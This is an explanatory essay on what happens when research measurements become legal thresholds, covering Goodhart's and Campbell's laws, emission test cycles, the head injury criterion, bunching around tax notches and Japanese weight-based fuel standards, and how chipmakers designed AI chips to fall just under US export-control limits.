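# What Happens When Research Measurements Become Regulatory Thresholds

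## From measurement to legal threshold: the basic ideas

A Peugeot 3008 diesel built to Euro 6, the European emission standard in force in 2016, was allowed to emit at most 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in a laboratory test. British government testers recorded 1,104 milligrams per kilometre when they drove one on public roads, according to AM Online's *All manufacturers breach NOx levels in real world emissions tests* (2016). The manufacturer could keep selling the car because the limit applied to the laboratory result.

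Governments often attach a legal duty to a particular value of a measurement that engineers or researchers devised for other purposes, such as comparing engines or ranking borrowers. The people being measured then have a reason to change the result. Some of what they do also changes what the number means, and the regulator eventually has to decide whether to keep, repair or replace the test.

### The chain from concern to consequence

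The Department for Transport's *Vehicle Emissions Testing Programme* (2016), the official account of the British tests, covers all five steps between the air people breathe and the manufacturer's legal duty.

1. The quantity of concern is the harm that nitrogen dioxide does to people near busy roads. In the places where British air exceeded the legal concentration, transport accounted on average for 80% of the nitrogen oxides at the roadside.

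2. The proxy measure, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for the one the rule cares about, is the mass of nitrogen oxides that a single car emits per kilometre.

3. The measuring procedure fixes how to obtain that figure. Technicians leave the car in a room at 20 to 30°C, put its driven wheels on rollers, start the engine from cold and follow a test cycle, which is a fixed schedule of speed against time.

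4. The threshold, the value at which a legal duty, ban or benefit begins, is 80 milligrams per kilometre for Euro 6 diesels. It was 180 for the previous generation, Euro 5.

5. The legal consequence is the grant or refusal of type approval, the official certification of a model before sale. Without the certificate the manufacturer cannot sell the model at all.

A rule can fail at any of these steps. The air in a street depends on how many diesels use it and how far they travel, as well as on what each emits per kilometre. The measured emissions also depend on the test procedure. The Euro 6 cars in the British programme averaged 41 milligrams on the official test. When the testers ran the same cycle with the engine already warm, the average rose to 78. On a test track, with the driver following the same speeds, emissions were about four and a half times the warm laboratory result. In ordinary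 traffic the average was 500, about twelve times the official test result. The testers' equipment and a passenger added some 220 kilograms to the car outside the laboratory, but the department's modelling put the effect of that weight at 10% or less.

Rules in quite different fields use measurements to set limits or make decisions. Governments limit the pollution and fuel use of cars as measured in a laboratory. Crash tests turn readings from an instrumented dummy into pass marks and star ratings. Credit scores, which rank borrowers by how likely they are to default, help lenders decide who gets a loan and on what terms. Banking rules let some banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they must hold. American export controls use a chip's computing performance to decide whether a company may ship it to China. Several laws on artificial intelligence use training compute,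 the total number of arithmetic steps used to train a model, to identify models that need extra attention.

### Two kinds of validity

A proxy can be judged on its construct validity and its predictive validity, and a driving test shows the difference. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. A driving test is meant to measure whether a learner can drive safely in traffic, but if learners can pass by rehearsing the few routes that start at the local test centre, it partly measures their memory of those routes. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts real outcomes. A driving test has predictive validity to the extent that people who pass with few faults go on to have fewer crashes than people who barely pass.

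A measure can have predictive validity with hardly any construct validity. Suppose that learners who book the first appointment of the morning crash less, perhaps because they are more cautious. An insurer could quietly use booking times to predict crashes for years. If the licensing authority then announced that it would pass anyone who booked a morning appointment, everybody would book one, and booking times would no longer predict crashes. A test of steering and braking should remain more predictive, since learning to steer and brake is a fairly easy way to pass it. Evidence of predictive validity from before a rule takes effect is therefore weak evidence about what the measure will predict afterwards. Construct validity gives only partial protection, as the learner with the memorised routes shows.

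Both kinds come in degrees. In a paper from the 1970s (reprinted 2011), the American psychologist Donald Campbell credited his own profession with recognising "degrees of validity lying between total worthlessness and utter perfection", and with being willing to use measures it knew to be partly biased. Regulators also seldom have a perfect measure, and they need to know how far an imperfect one can support a legal duty.

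### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the popular version

The economist Charles Goodhart watched a forecasting relationship fail in much the way that the booking times would. In 1970, while working at the Bank of England, he found a fairly stable relationship in Britain between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this finding as one argument for ending direct limits on bank lending, because if the relationship was stable, interest rates alone could control the growth of money. The limits ended in 1971. Over the next two years, bank lending and "broad" money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than the relationship implied.

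Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, a memoir of his career, attributes much of this to the change of system itself. Banks, now free to compete for deposits, offered much better interest. At times, he thinks, some customers may even have been able to profit by borrowing money and depositing it straight back. The relationship for a narrower definition of money continued to hold. In most developed countries such relationships broke down in the same years, and the worst failure almost always involved the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

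This last observation gave Goodhart the idea for what he calls a "jocular footnote" in a 1975 conference paper, which he later collected as Goodhart (1984) in *Problems of Monetary Management*. In its original wording, Goodhart's law is that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". Steele (1999) points out in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that these regularities are real, not statistical flukes. However, they depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected, and a new policy changes those institutions. The law can operate even when nobody cheats or measures badly, because the new policy breaks the link between the quantity the authority watches and the quantity it wants to influence.

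Campbell's law comes from his writing on how governments evaluate social programmes. He proposed that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely the indicator will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to track. His police example shows both effects. Where superiors judged a police force by the proportion of crimes it solved, officers could fail to record complaints that they did not expect to solve, which inflated the rate. A burglar caught in the act could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to a string of old burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed, which undermined justice. In a teaching experiment in Texarkana, the organisers paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to its questions.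 Campbell thought that the same sort of test could be a valuable indicator under normal teaching.

He described his evidence as "predominantly anecdotal" and proposed that the law held at least in the United States. He also named two indicators that seemed relatively immune to it, the census and the cost-of-living index, and urged researchers to find out why.

The best-known version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from neither Goodhart nor Campbell. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used it in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, adapting a remark by Keith Hoskin, a writer on accountability. The sentence is handy, but it makes the failure all or nothing, whereas Campbell described a matter of degree. It also does not distinguish a relationship that breaks down from a number that somebody falsifies. Goodhart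 himself left out "tend to" when he restated his law in 1997. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) remark on how widely people have stretched the original, and argue that several distinct kinds of failure now share its name.

The difference matters in practice to anyone who drafts a rule. Goodhart's wording raises the question of whether a proxy tracked the real quantity only because nobody yet had a reason to disturb it. Campbell's raises the questions of how much depends on the number and who can alter it. The popular version predicts that every threshold will fail, which goes beyond either author's evidence.

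### Four responses to a threshold

A manufacturer whose new diesel emits 100 milligrams in the laboratory, against the limit of 80, could make a real improvement, such as fitting better exhaust treatment, so that the car emits less wherever its owner drives it. Or it could resort to gaming, improving the measured value without a matching improvement in the underlying quantity, for instance by tuning the engine to run cleanly only near the speeds and temperatures of the test. Volkswagen's software, which recognised the test and behaved differently outside it, was an extreme case of gaming.

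The manufacturer can also cut the car's emissions to 79 milligrams, just under the limit, and stop there, even if cutting another 30 would have cost very little. The reduction is genuine but as small as the rule permits. When many firms do this, the result is bunching, an unusual concentration of products just on the favourable side of the threshold. The manufacturer can instead leave the rule's scope by dropping diesel engines or by redesigning the vehicle so that it falls into a category with a looser limit. Leaving may be good or bad for the public. A firm that replaces a diesel with an electric car, for example, leaves the scope of the diesel limit and also cuts pollution.

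Firms mix these responses, as the British figures suggest. On the road, the Euro 5 cars averaged 1,135 milligrams and the Euro 6 cars 500, a fall of 56%. The limit also fell by 56%, from 180 to 80. Tightening the limit therefore seems to have cut emissions in real driving proportionally, though both generations still emitted more than six times their limits. The sample was small, about twenty cars of each generation, and the record over a longer period is worse. The Department for Transport notes that between 2000 and 2014 the limits fell by 85% but emissions on the road fell by only about 40%.

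Such a gap does not prove gaming. The official cycle was more than twenty years old, and critics had long said that it did not represent real driving. Manufacturers also told the investigators that their emission controls had to work less hard in cold weather to protect the engine. A gap that exists when the rule takes effect suggests that the test had weak construct validity when the regulator adopted it. If the gap widens each year while the test stays the same, manufacturers' responses become the more likely explanation.

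### Why regulators still want a number

Although much can go wrong with numerical thresholds, there are four good reasons why few regulators simply require that cars be "clean" and let inspectors judge.

Certainty matters most to the firms. The department's investigators observed that design work on some of the Euro 5 cars may have begun a decade earlier. A company that commits money so far ahead needs to know what will count as compliance, and engineers can design for a limit of 180 milligrams on a published test.

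A legal test also has to treat manufacturers equally. The European Environment Agency says the current European test for carbon dioxide and fuel consumption aims both to represent real driving and to give results that are comparable between vehicles. These aims conflict. Because the British road tests were realistic, traffic, weather and driving style varied from day to day, and the department warned readers not to compare one car with another. It tested a second Range Rover Sport because the first had been tested on a cold day. A manufacturer could fairly complain if it lost its approval because of the weather.

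A numerical limit also makes enforcement faster. A new car model has to meet around 60 standards before approval, and a laboratory can run a fixed procedure quickly and repeatedly. The British road programme, by contrast, took six months to cover fewer than forty cars.

Finally, a number is easier to defend in court. A dispute over whether a car emitted more than 80 milligrams on a specified test is much narrower than one over defeat devices, mechanisms that reduce emission control in normal driving but not during the official test. The rules on these devices allow a manufacturer to reduce emission control where this is necessary to prevent engine damage. Whether a system is "necessary" is a matter of engineering judgement, and the manufacturer knows far more about it than the regulator does. The department concluded that European law needed improving to remove the uncertainty.

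### Limits, ratings and triggers

How strongly people respond to a threshold depends on what happens when they cross it. The nitrogen oxide standard is a binding limit, so a manufacturer cannot sell a car that measures 81 but gains nothing under the rule by cutting emissions from 79 to 40. The pressure is therefore intense near the limit and absent below it, which encourages manufacturers both to game the measurement and to aim just under the limit.

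Crash-test stars are a public rating. Even the lowest rating does not keep a car off the market, though a separate legal minimum may. Buyers reward higher ratings for as long as they care about another star, so manufacturers have a reason to go well past the legal minimum. They also have a reason to concentrate on whatever the raters test.

In AI law, training compute mostly serves as a trigger for further scrutiny. A developer that passes the threshold may still release its model but must do more, such as test it for dangerous abilities and report the results. A trigger can use a cruder proxy than a limit can, because closer examination follows. A harmless model above the threshold creates extra work for its developer, whereas a limit set at the same level would ban the model. The more serious error is a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, since nobody is then required to examine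 it. Developers also have less reason to evade a trigger than a ban if the extra duties are light, but as those duties grow heavier, a trigger works more like a limit.

One figure can serve several of these purposes at once. European law limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, using laboratory values. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) points out that the same values also inform buyers and determine taxes and subsidies in many countries. The official value for plug-in hybrids, which run on a battery or on fuel, is based on much more electric driving than drivers actually do. Models registered in 2024 averaged 145 grams per kilometre on the road, compared with an official 24, according to an analysis by the campaign group Transport and Environment reported in The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official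 rating*.

Averaging carries the error in the hybrid's rating into the manufacturer's official figure. A manufacturer that sells one such hybrid for every petrol car rated at 150 grams has an official average of 87 grams. Using the hybrid's road figure instead of its rating raises the average to about 148, even if the petrol car's rating is exactly right. The buyer who chose the hybrid for its rating and the treasury that subsidised it also relied on the 24-gram rating.

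## What is fixed when a test is written into law: driving cycles and the head injury criterion

A government that adopts a test usually adopts the whole procedure, including choices its designers made because their equipment was limited or because they were studying only one city. Two American examples grew out of research by engineers in Los Angeles who wanted to reproduce a commute in a laboratory and scientists in Detroit who wanted to know how hard a blow the human head can take. Both entered federal vehicle standards in the early 1970s, and car makers still test against versions of them.

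### A Los Angeles commute on rollers

Hass and colleagues (1966), in *Laboratory Simulation of Driving Conditions in the Los Angeles Area*, used a single car to find a street route that represented morning rush-hour trips, so that a laboratory could measure exhaust under similar conditions. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Federal Test Procedure Review Project* (1993), employees of California's Vehicle Pollution Laboratory commuted in a 1964 Chevrolet fitted with instruments that recorded engine speed and load. The engineers then tried streets near the laboratory until they found a 12-mile route, which they called LA4, that worked the engine in much the same way.

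Federal regulators wanted a test cycle that any laboratory could follow. In 1970, six drivers from EPA's West Coast laboratory each drove a 1969 Chevrolet over the LA4 route. Five of the recordings were surprisingly similar. The engineers discarded the sixth, whose driver had accelerated much harder, and kept the one of the other five whose duration was closest to the average. The American test cycle is therefore an edited recording of one person's drive. The engineers first removed hard acceleration, which later proved very important.

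The engineers then cut some stretches between stops and shortened others, because a 1969 survey had put the average Los Angeles trip at 7.5 miles. They also capped acceleration and braking at 3.3 miles per hour per second, because the belts on the laboratory rollers of the time, called dynamometers, could not handle more. At that rate, a car needs about 18 seconds to reach 60 miles per hour. Emissions on the short cycle correlated very closely with emissions on the full route, which suggested that the engineers had shortened LA4 faithfully but did not show that LA4 resembled driving anywhere else.

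*Development of the Federal Urban Driving Schedule* (Kruse and Huls, 1973) describes the finished schedule, which covers 7.46 miles in 1,372 seconds, an average of 19.6 miles per hour. Manufacturers have used it to certify new cars since the 1972 model year. For 1975, EPA added a warm start, in which the driver repeats the first 505 seconds after ten minutes with the engine off. This longer version, FTP-75 (for Federal Test Procedure), covers 11.04 miles in 1,877 seconds of driving, an average of 21.2 miles per hour. The repeated part raises the average because it is driven at about 26 miles per hour, according to DieselNet's *FTP-72 (UDDS)*, a reference page on test cycles. EPA also fixed the fuel, the room temperature (68 to 86°F) and the time the car must stand before its cold start (12 to 36 hours).

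### Europe's cycle of straight lines

European regulators designed their cycle on paper. The diesels in the British programme had followed this cycle, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), for their official results. Its urban part dates from 1970 and was meant to represent traffic in cities such as Paris and Rome. The driver accelerates at a constant rate to 15 kilometres per hour, holds that speed, brakes to a stop, and then does much the same at 32 and 50. The driver repeats this 195-second sequence four times. In the early 1990s regulators added a 400-second part for faster roads, which reaches 120 kilometres per hour for about ten seconds. The whole cycle covers some 11 kilometres in 1,180 seconds, an average of about 21 miles per hour, almost the same as FTP-75.

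The American and European cycles differ greatly in ways their averages don't show. On a graph, the American cycle looks like real driving, with constant small corrections, while the European one looks like a row of trapezoids. The European cycle's hardest acceleration is about 2.3 miles per hour per second, gentler than even the American cap. Straight lines suit a legal test because any technician can follow them closely and a second laboratory can repeat the result. But they also keep the engine at a few speeds and loads, which engineers can tune for.

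Kuhler and Karstens (1978), in *Improved Driving Cycle for Testing Automotive Exhaust Emissions*, found that the American cycle, which was recorded from real driving, approximated driving in European cities well. They wanted to change its length and the treatment of engine warm-up, and proposed a 445-second cycle derived from it. European regulators kept their existing cycle, which had been drawn up rather than recorded. Until 2000, their test procedure also included 40 seconds of idling before exhaust collection began, which left out some of the highest emissions of a cold start.

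### What the cycles left out

EPA had little information on how Americans really drove until 1992, when it and the car manufacturers fitted recorders to private cars in several cities. Congress had by then ordered a review of the test. EPA compared the cycle with the results from Baltimore:

| | American test | Baltimore drivers, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest speed | 56.7 mph | almost 95 mph |
| Average speed | 19.6 mph | 24.5 mph |
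| Hardest acceleration | 3.3 mph per second | 15 mph per second |
| Average trip | 7.5 miles | 4.9 miles |
| Starts with a cold engine | 43% | under 25% |
| Starts with a hot catalyst | 57% | about 30% |

EPA's *Final Technical Report on Aggressive Driving Behavior* (1995) found that nearly 13% of driving time across three cities involved combinations of speed and acceleration that the cycle never reaches. The cycle also has no hills, and it smooths out the small changes of speed that real drivers constantly make. The NEDC had the same limitations, except for the cap on speed. Neither test included air conditioning or a start in winter temperatures.

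Some errors did not favour the manufacturer. The American test included a higher proportion of cold starts than Baltimore drivers made, and its speeds in the first few minutes were higher than theirs. A list of differences between a test and real driving therefore does not by itself show that the test understates emissions.

Hard acceleration was the most important omission because of how catalysts work. A catalyst in a modern petrol car can remove more than 98% of the hydrocarbons and 99% of the carbon monoxide, but only while the engine burns a precise mixture of air and fuel. Manufacturers often set engines to burn extra fuel under heavy load, partly to keep the catalyst from overheating, and emissions of both gases can then rise 20 to 100 times. California's Air Resources Board tested ten cars in 1990 and calculated that adding one 16-second acceleration to the official test could double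 its carbon monoxide result.

Cars of the 1972 model year did not have such catalysts, so leaving out hard acceleration probably did much less harm at first than it did twenty years later. The test's construct validity fell because the cars changed, even though nobody had altered the test.

By 1995 laboratories had dynamometers that could handle realistic accelerations, so the reason for the test's cap on acceleration had gone. EPA would still add a new test only if the driving missing from the old one produced a significant share of emissions and testing it would lead manufacturers to build cleaner cars. It decided that some of the missing driving met these conditions, and EPA's *Motor Vehicle Emissions Federal Test Procedure Revisions* (1996) added supplementary tests for aggressive driving and air conditioning. Europe began to replace the NEDC in 2017, but the old American cycle remains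 in force alongside its supplements. The federal regulation, as the compliance publisher J. J. Keller reproduces it, still defines the basic test by the 1975 sequence.

### From cadaver heads to a tolerance curve

The American head injury standard was based on much less evidence. In 1954 the Ford Motor Company commissioned Wayne State University in Detroit to find out how hard a forward impact with a steel block the head could tolerate (Fenner, Thomas and colleagues, 2005, *Final Report of Workshop on Criteria for Head Injury and Helmet Standards*). The researchers dropped embalmed cadaver heads, forehead first, onto hard flat surfaces, measured the acceleration and looked for skull fractures.

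The researchers wanted to study brain injury, but an embalmed head cannot have a concussion, so they used skull fracture as a stand-in. They chose it because doctors had noticed that the two injuries tended to occur together. *Development of Improved Injury Criteria* (Eppinger, Sun and colleagues, 1999), a report for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, put the overlap at 80%. Today's head injury standard therefore uses a dummy's head to represent a dead person's skull, which in turn represents a living brain.

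The result was the Wayne State Tolerance Curve, published in its first form in 1960. It shows that the brain can withstand a higher acceleration if the blow is shorter. For longer blows, the researchers added animal experiments and sled rides by human volunteers. None of these volunteers had any apparent injury, according to *Development of Improved Injury Criteria* (Kleinberger, Sun and colleagues, 1998), the predecessor of the 1999 report. The long-duration end of the curve therefore shows accelerations that people had survived unharmed, and harm may begin well above it.

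In the review *Fundamentals of Impact Biomechanics*, the Wayne State engineer King (2000) concedes that the curve rests on very few data points and questionable instruments, but cites later primate experiments that confirmed it. So the basic trade-off between acceleration and duration seems sound, but the evidence for any exact number on the curve is much weaker.

### The formula

Charles Gadd of General Motors turned the curve into a score in 1966. Multiplying the tolerable duration by the acceleration raised to the power 2.5 gives roughly the same number everywhere on the curve. Gadd's Severity Index adds up this quantity over the whole blow, with acceleration in multiples of gravity (g) and time in seconds. He picked 1,000 as the danger line because it matched some of the Wayne State data. Doubling the duration of a steady blow doubles its score, while doubling the acceleration multiplies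 the score by about 5.7.

In 1971 John Versace of Ford pointed out that the curve described average accelerations, so a score based on it should use averages too. NHTSA modified Versace's formula and in 1972 proposed it for Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208, which covers the protection of occupants in frontal crashes. This is the Head Injury Criterion, or HIC:

HIC = the maximum, over all t1 and t2, of (t2 − t1) × [mean acceleration in g between t1 and t2]^2.5

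To calculate HIC, a computer tries every possible start time t1 and end time t2 in the recording from the dummy's head and keeps the highest score. Suppose a head undergoes 100 g for 5 milliseconds and then 20 g for another 45. Gadd's index covers the whole 50 milliseconds and gives 580. HIC covers only the highest-scoring stretch, the first 5 milliseconds, and gives 500. The limit stayed at 1,000 when HIC replaced Gadd's index.

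### Two windows, two limits

At first the interval between t1 and t2 could be any length, so a long and fairly gentle deceleration could fail. A steady 40 g for a tenth of a second scores 1,012, just over the limit of 1,000. Tests with volunteers suggested that injury was unlikely in such long events, and NHTSA accepted this in 1986. One proposal was to cap the interval at about 17 milliseconds. With the limit unchanged, that would have cut the failure rate in the available crash tests from 46% to 35%. The agency chose 36 milliseconds instead, more because it did not want to relax the standard that much than because of any discovery about the brain. The 36-millisecond cap allows an average of 60 g over a long pulse.

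Prasad and Mertz had already recommended a 15-millisecond window in *The Position of the United States Delegation* (1985), after reviewing the cadaver data. In the late 1990s the American car manufacturers' association asked NHTSA for the same window with a limit reduced to 700, which Canada already used. It argued that no specimen in the original skull fracture data had been injured with a HIC duration above 13 milliseconds. It also cited volunteers restrained by air bags who had scored over 1,000 on the existing measure without skull fracture or brain injury. NHTSA agreed and made the change in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000), a rule mainly about safer air bags.

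The effect of changing the window and limit depends on the shape of the blow. For a constant 60 g lasting 36 milliseconds, the score is 60 to the power 2.5, about 27,886, multiplied by the window's length in seconds. The long window counts all 36 milliseconds and gives about 1,004, just over its limit of 1,000. The short window counts only 15 milliseconds and gives about 418, well under its limit of 700.

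A pulse can also pass the old rule and fail the new one. A constant 90 g lasting 10 milliseconds does this, because it fits inside both windows and scores 768 on each. For constant pulses, the new rule is stricter below about 21 milliseconds and the old one was stricter above that.

Real crash pulses are uneven, and most cars of the 1990s were some distance from either limit. Eppinger and colleagues applied both rules to 295 government crash tests. The dummy passed both rules in 260 tests, failed both in 18, passed only the old rule in 10 and passed only the new one in 7. The number of failures rose only from 25 to 28, but the result changed in 17 tests. NHTSA presented the change as equally strict for long events and deliberately stricter for short ones, where it thought the link between HIC and brain injury was uncertain.

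### What a score of 1,000 means

The limit of 1,000 was not based on a decision about what risk of injury was acceptable. Estimates of the risk came later, and they disagree. The main data set consists of 54 cadaver head impacts, in which one skull fractured at a score of 450 and another did not fracture at 2,351. Kleinberger and colleagues report a curve, fitted to these data in 1993, that gives a 47% risk of skull fracture at 1,000 and about 31% at 700. Yet Fenner and colleagues report a widely used estimate, from Prasad and Mertz's earlier analysis, of only a 5% risk at 700.

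The choice of window cannot explain a sixfold difference, because the longest HIC duration in the data was about 10 milliseconds. The statistical method probably explains much of it. With 54 impacts, and cadavers that varied so much, the choice of method can change the result a lot. HIC clearly predicts fractures to some extent, since higher scores go with more fractures, but it is far less clear what a car buyer can infer from a score near the legal limit.

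The limits for children involved more guesswork. NHTSA had hardly any data on children's heads, so it scaled the adult limit. Kleinberger and colleagues tried three methods for a one-year-old. Adjusting only for head size gave 1,344, which would mean that infants tolerate worse blows than adults. Adjusting for softer infant bone gave 138. The third method used tendon strength in place of the strength of the seams in a baby's skull, and gave 659. The agency proposed 660, then 390 when it moved to the shorter window. The 390 limit has the same legal force as the adult limit but rests on several more assumptions.

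The formula also spread to motorcycle and racing helmets. The European helmet standard set the limit at 2,400. The international motor sport federation's newer standard for racing drivers set it at 3,500. Andrew Mellor, who presented that standard at the workshop Fenner and colleagues describe, said the choice was not based on empirical evidence about injuries or deaths. The American Snell standard did not use HIC. When Snell's researchers tested similar helmets from one manufacturer, the Snell version exceeded the European HIC limit, and the European version failed Snell's harder impact tests. Workshop participants generally agreed that HIC did not belong in crash helmet standards. *On the Use of the Head Injury Criterion*, a 1975 paper on motorcycle helmets, had reached much the same conclusion a few years after the formula appeared.

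### Why regulators kept it

The most serious criticism is that HIC leaves out rotation. Twisting the head shears the brain's tissue and can tear the veins around it, but a head that spins without straight-line acceleration would score zero. James Newman, a helmet engineer at the 2005 workshop, said that current thinking linked most head injury to rotation. He also objected that HIC was designed for frontal impacts and does not account for the type of injury. Another participant cited experiments suggesting that people tolerate only about half as much from a blow to the side of the head. The dummy is also a problem because its head is essentially a padded aluminium shell, which does not bend under load as a skull does.

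Newman also gave the best defence of HIC on this point. In experiments, straight-line and rotational acceleration correlate strongly because a blow that causes one usually causes the other, so a rule that limits straight-line acceleration will tend to limit rotational acceleration as well. But this is the kind of regularity Goodhart had in mind. The correlation describes the impacts that researchers happened to test, and a designer who works only to lower HIC has no reason to preserve it. An air bag that stops the head gently but lets it twist could unintentionally weaken the correlation.

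NHTSA looked for alternatives to the head injury criterion in 1998. The most promising were computer models of the brain, but the agency judged it premature to base a rule on them. King writes more generally that no substitute had proved acceptable to either the government or researchers. Finding one would require more animal experiments, which ethical concerns restrict. King adds that many safety standards had fallen behind the science because governments find it hard to change them once they are in force.

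When the agency changed the criterion's time window in 1986 and again in 2000, it checked how many existing crash tests would change from pass to fail. It could do this because the old recordings contained all the data the new calculation needed. They would be much less useful for a measure of rotation unless the dummies had carried sensors for it.

NHTSA's researchers later developed such a measure, the Brain Injury Criterion (BrIC), which is based on how fast the head rotates. In an abstract for the Stapp Car Crash Conference, Dominic Demma and colleagues report that, according to recent studies, BrIC predicts far more severe brain injuries than real crashes produce.

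## Products designed to fall just below a threshold: car weights, fuel ratings and AI chips

NHTSA could check a new head injury limit against old crash recordings, but not against cars that manufacturers had not yet designed. Once engineers know a limit, they design with it in mind. The clearest sign of this is bunching, in which many products land just on the favorable side of the limit.

### How economists measure bunching

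Suppose a government charges $1,000 on every appliance that scores 100 or more on a test of electricity use. A manufacturer that cuts a model's score from 101 to 99 saves $1,000 on each sale, but cutting it further to 80 saves no more tax. Economists call such a jump in tax a notch. Kleven (2016), in the review *Bunching*, distinguishes a notch from a kink, where only the rate changes, as when a government taxes each dollar above some income more heavily. The incentive near a notch is much stronger, since going over by even the smallest amount costs the full $1,000.

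To measure the response, a researcher compares the models on sale with those that would probably be on sale without the tax. Here is an imaginary market of 320 models:

| Score | 80–84 | 85–89 | 90–94 | 95–99 | 100–104 | 105–109 | 110–114 | 115–119 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models on sale | 41 | 39 | 40 | 75 | 12 | 33 | 41 | 39 |
| Expected without the tax | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

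The researcher sets aside the three groups nearest the line, whose numbers the tax may have changed, and draws a smooth curve through the rest. In this example the curve is flat at 40 models per group. The group just under the line has 35 more models than the curve implies, which is the excess mass, and the two groups just above the line have 35 fewer in total. The two figures should match because the extra models below the line would otherwise have been above it. Manufacturers therefore seem to have redesigned 35 of the 80 models that would have scored between 100 and 109, or 44%.

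Nobody can observe the bottom row, so a crowd at 99 might have some other cause, such as a liking for scores under a round number. The best evidence comes when the government moves the line and the crowd moves with it. Measuring how strongly people respond is harder than showing that they respond. *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, by Blomquist, Newey and colleagues, shows that researchers cannot estimate the strength of the response to income tax from the amount of bunching alone, without assuming something about how incomes would otherwise be spread. The same caution applies to other thresholds, such as the credit score of 620 that many American mortgage lenders have used.

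### Fuel ratings and the Gas Guzzler Tax

The US Gas Guzzler Tax increases in steps as fuel economy falls, with a step at almost every mile per gallon. A manufacturer pays nothing on a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon or more, $1,000 on one rated just below that, and more at each further step, up to $7,700 below 12.5. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that car makers adjusted their ratings precisely, so that cars just qualified for a lower tax. They also found this kind of adjustment around the fuel economy labels that dealers must display. These labels show whole numbers, so a tiny improvement can add a full mile per gallon to the rating buyers see.

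These adjustments can save fuel, but the tax incentive bears little relation to how much. If a car is driven 12,000 miles a year for 13 years, raising its rating from 22.4 to 22.5 mpg saves about 31 gallons, worth perhaps $100, and saves the manufacturer $1,000 in tax. Raising another car from 21.6 to 22.4 mpg saves about 258 gallons but doesn't reduce the tax, which is the same for both ratings. The manufacturer could reasonably spend several hundred dollars a car on the first improvement and has no tax reason to make the second. The money spent on the first would have saved far more fuel elsewhere. A tax that rose smoothly with fuel use would reward both changes in proportion to the fuel saved.

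### Japan's heavier cars

In Japan, some manufacturers met their fuel standard by making cars heavier. The government sets fuel economy targets by weight to avoid imposing much higher costs on makers of large cars than on makers of small ones. Until 2009, the targets fell in large steps as weight rose. A car of 1,510 kilograms had a target of 13 kilometres per litre, while a car of 1,520 kilograms had a target of 10.5, almost a fifth lower. Each company had to meet the average of its cars' targets, weighted by sales.

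In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2014) counted the versions of new vehicles sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, about 1,100 to 1,700 a year, in each 10-kilogram weight band. They compared the counts with a smooth curve fitted without the bands at the steps in the fuel-economy standard. At 1,520 kilograms there were 285 more versions than the curve predicted, nearly four times the expected number, and at 2,020 kilograms there were more than eight times as many as expected. When the government introduced narrower steps at different weights in 2009, the clusters moved to the new steps, which a preference for round numbers can't easily explain.

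Ito and Sallee estimate that manufacturers made about 10% of vehicles heavier in response to the policy, by 110 kilograms on average. The estimate of added weight depends more on assumptions, because researchers can observe that a car weighs 1,520 kilograms but not what it would have weighed without the policy. If manufacturers had mostly added weight to cars already close to a step, there would be a visible gap just below it. There was no obvious gap, so Ito and Sallee infer that the extra cars came from the whole range of weights between that step and the one below. They also assume that no car moved up more than one step, which makes their estimate of the added weight conservative.

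Extra weight increases fuel use, which the standard was meant to reduce. It also makes a car more dangerous to pedestrians and to people in other cars. Ito and Sallee estimate the safety cost at about $1 billion a year and roughly 100 additional deaths over the lifetime of each year's new cars. The estimate is rough, partly because it treats a share of vehicle versions as a share of sales, although some versions sell far more than others.

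A subsidy introduced in 2009 drew a more mixed response from carmakers. It gave buyers about $1,000 for any model that met the new target for its weight, or $700 for a kei car, a Japanese class of very small cars. Ito and Sallee followed 675 models from 2008 to 2012. Most of the larger cars that gained the subsidy became both heavier and more economical, while the kei cars that gained it mostly improved their fuel economy and became slightly lighter. The target hardly changes with weight among kei cars, so adding weight would have done little to help them qualify. Kei car buyers may also care more about fuel economy, but the contrast fits the explanation that the larger cars became heavier because heavier cars had easier targets.

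A flat standard would remove the incentive to add weight but put more of the cost on larger cars. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, the weight-based standard did better than a flat one when companies could not trade credits for exceeding it. A flat standard with trading did better still, because companies that could save fuel cheaply would do so and sell credits to the others, and nobody would gain by adding weight.

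### The first limits on AI chips

American export limits on AI chips give chipmakers the same incentive as carmakers to design products just below a threshold. There are too few chips to plot a smooth distribution, but anyone can compare a chip's specifications with the legal text. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used for AI, has repeatedly made versions for China that fall just below the limits.

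The first limits are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau, which is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, wanted to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military uses and surveillance. From October 2022 an exporter needed a licence for China, which the bureau would normally refuse, if a chip met two conditions at once:

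- It could exchange data with other chips, apart from memory, at 600 gigabytes per second or more.
- Its processing performance was 4,800 or more. This is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second reaches the limit exactly.

Nvidia's A100 barely met both limits, with a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second and an arithmetic speed score of 4,992. The newer H100 was far above them, at 900 gigabytes per second and about 15,800. The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to change only one specification. It made the A800 and H800, which kept the full arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but lowered the data transfer rate to 400 gigabytes per second.

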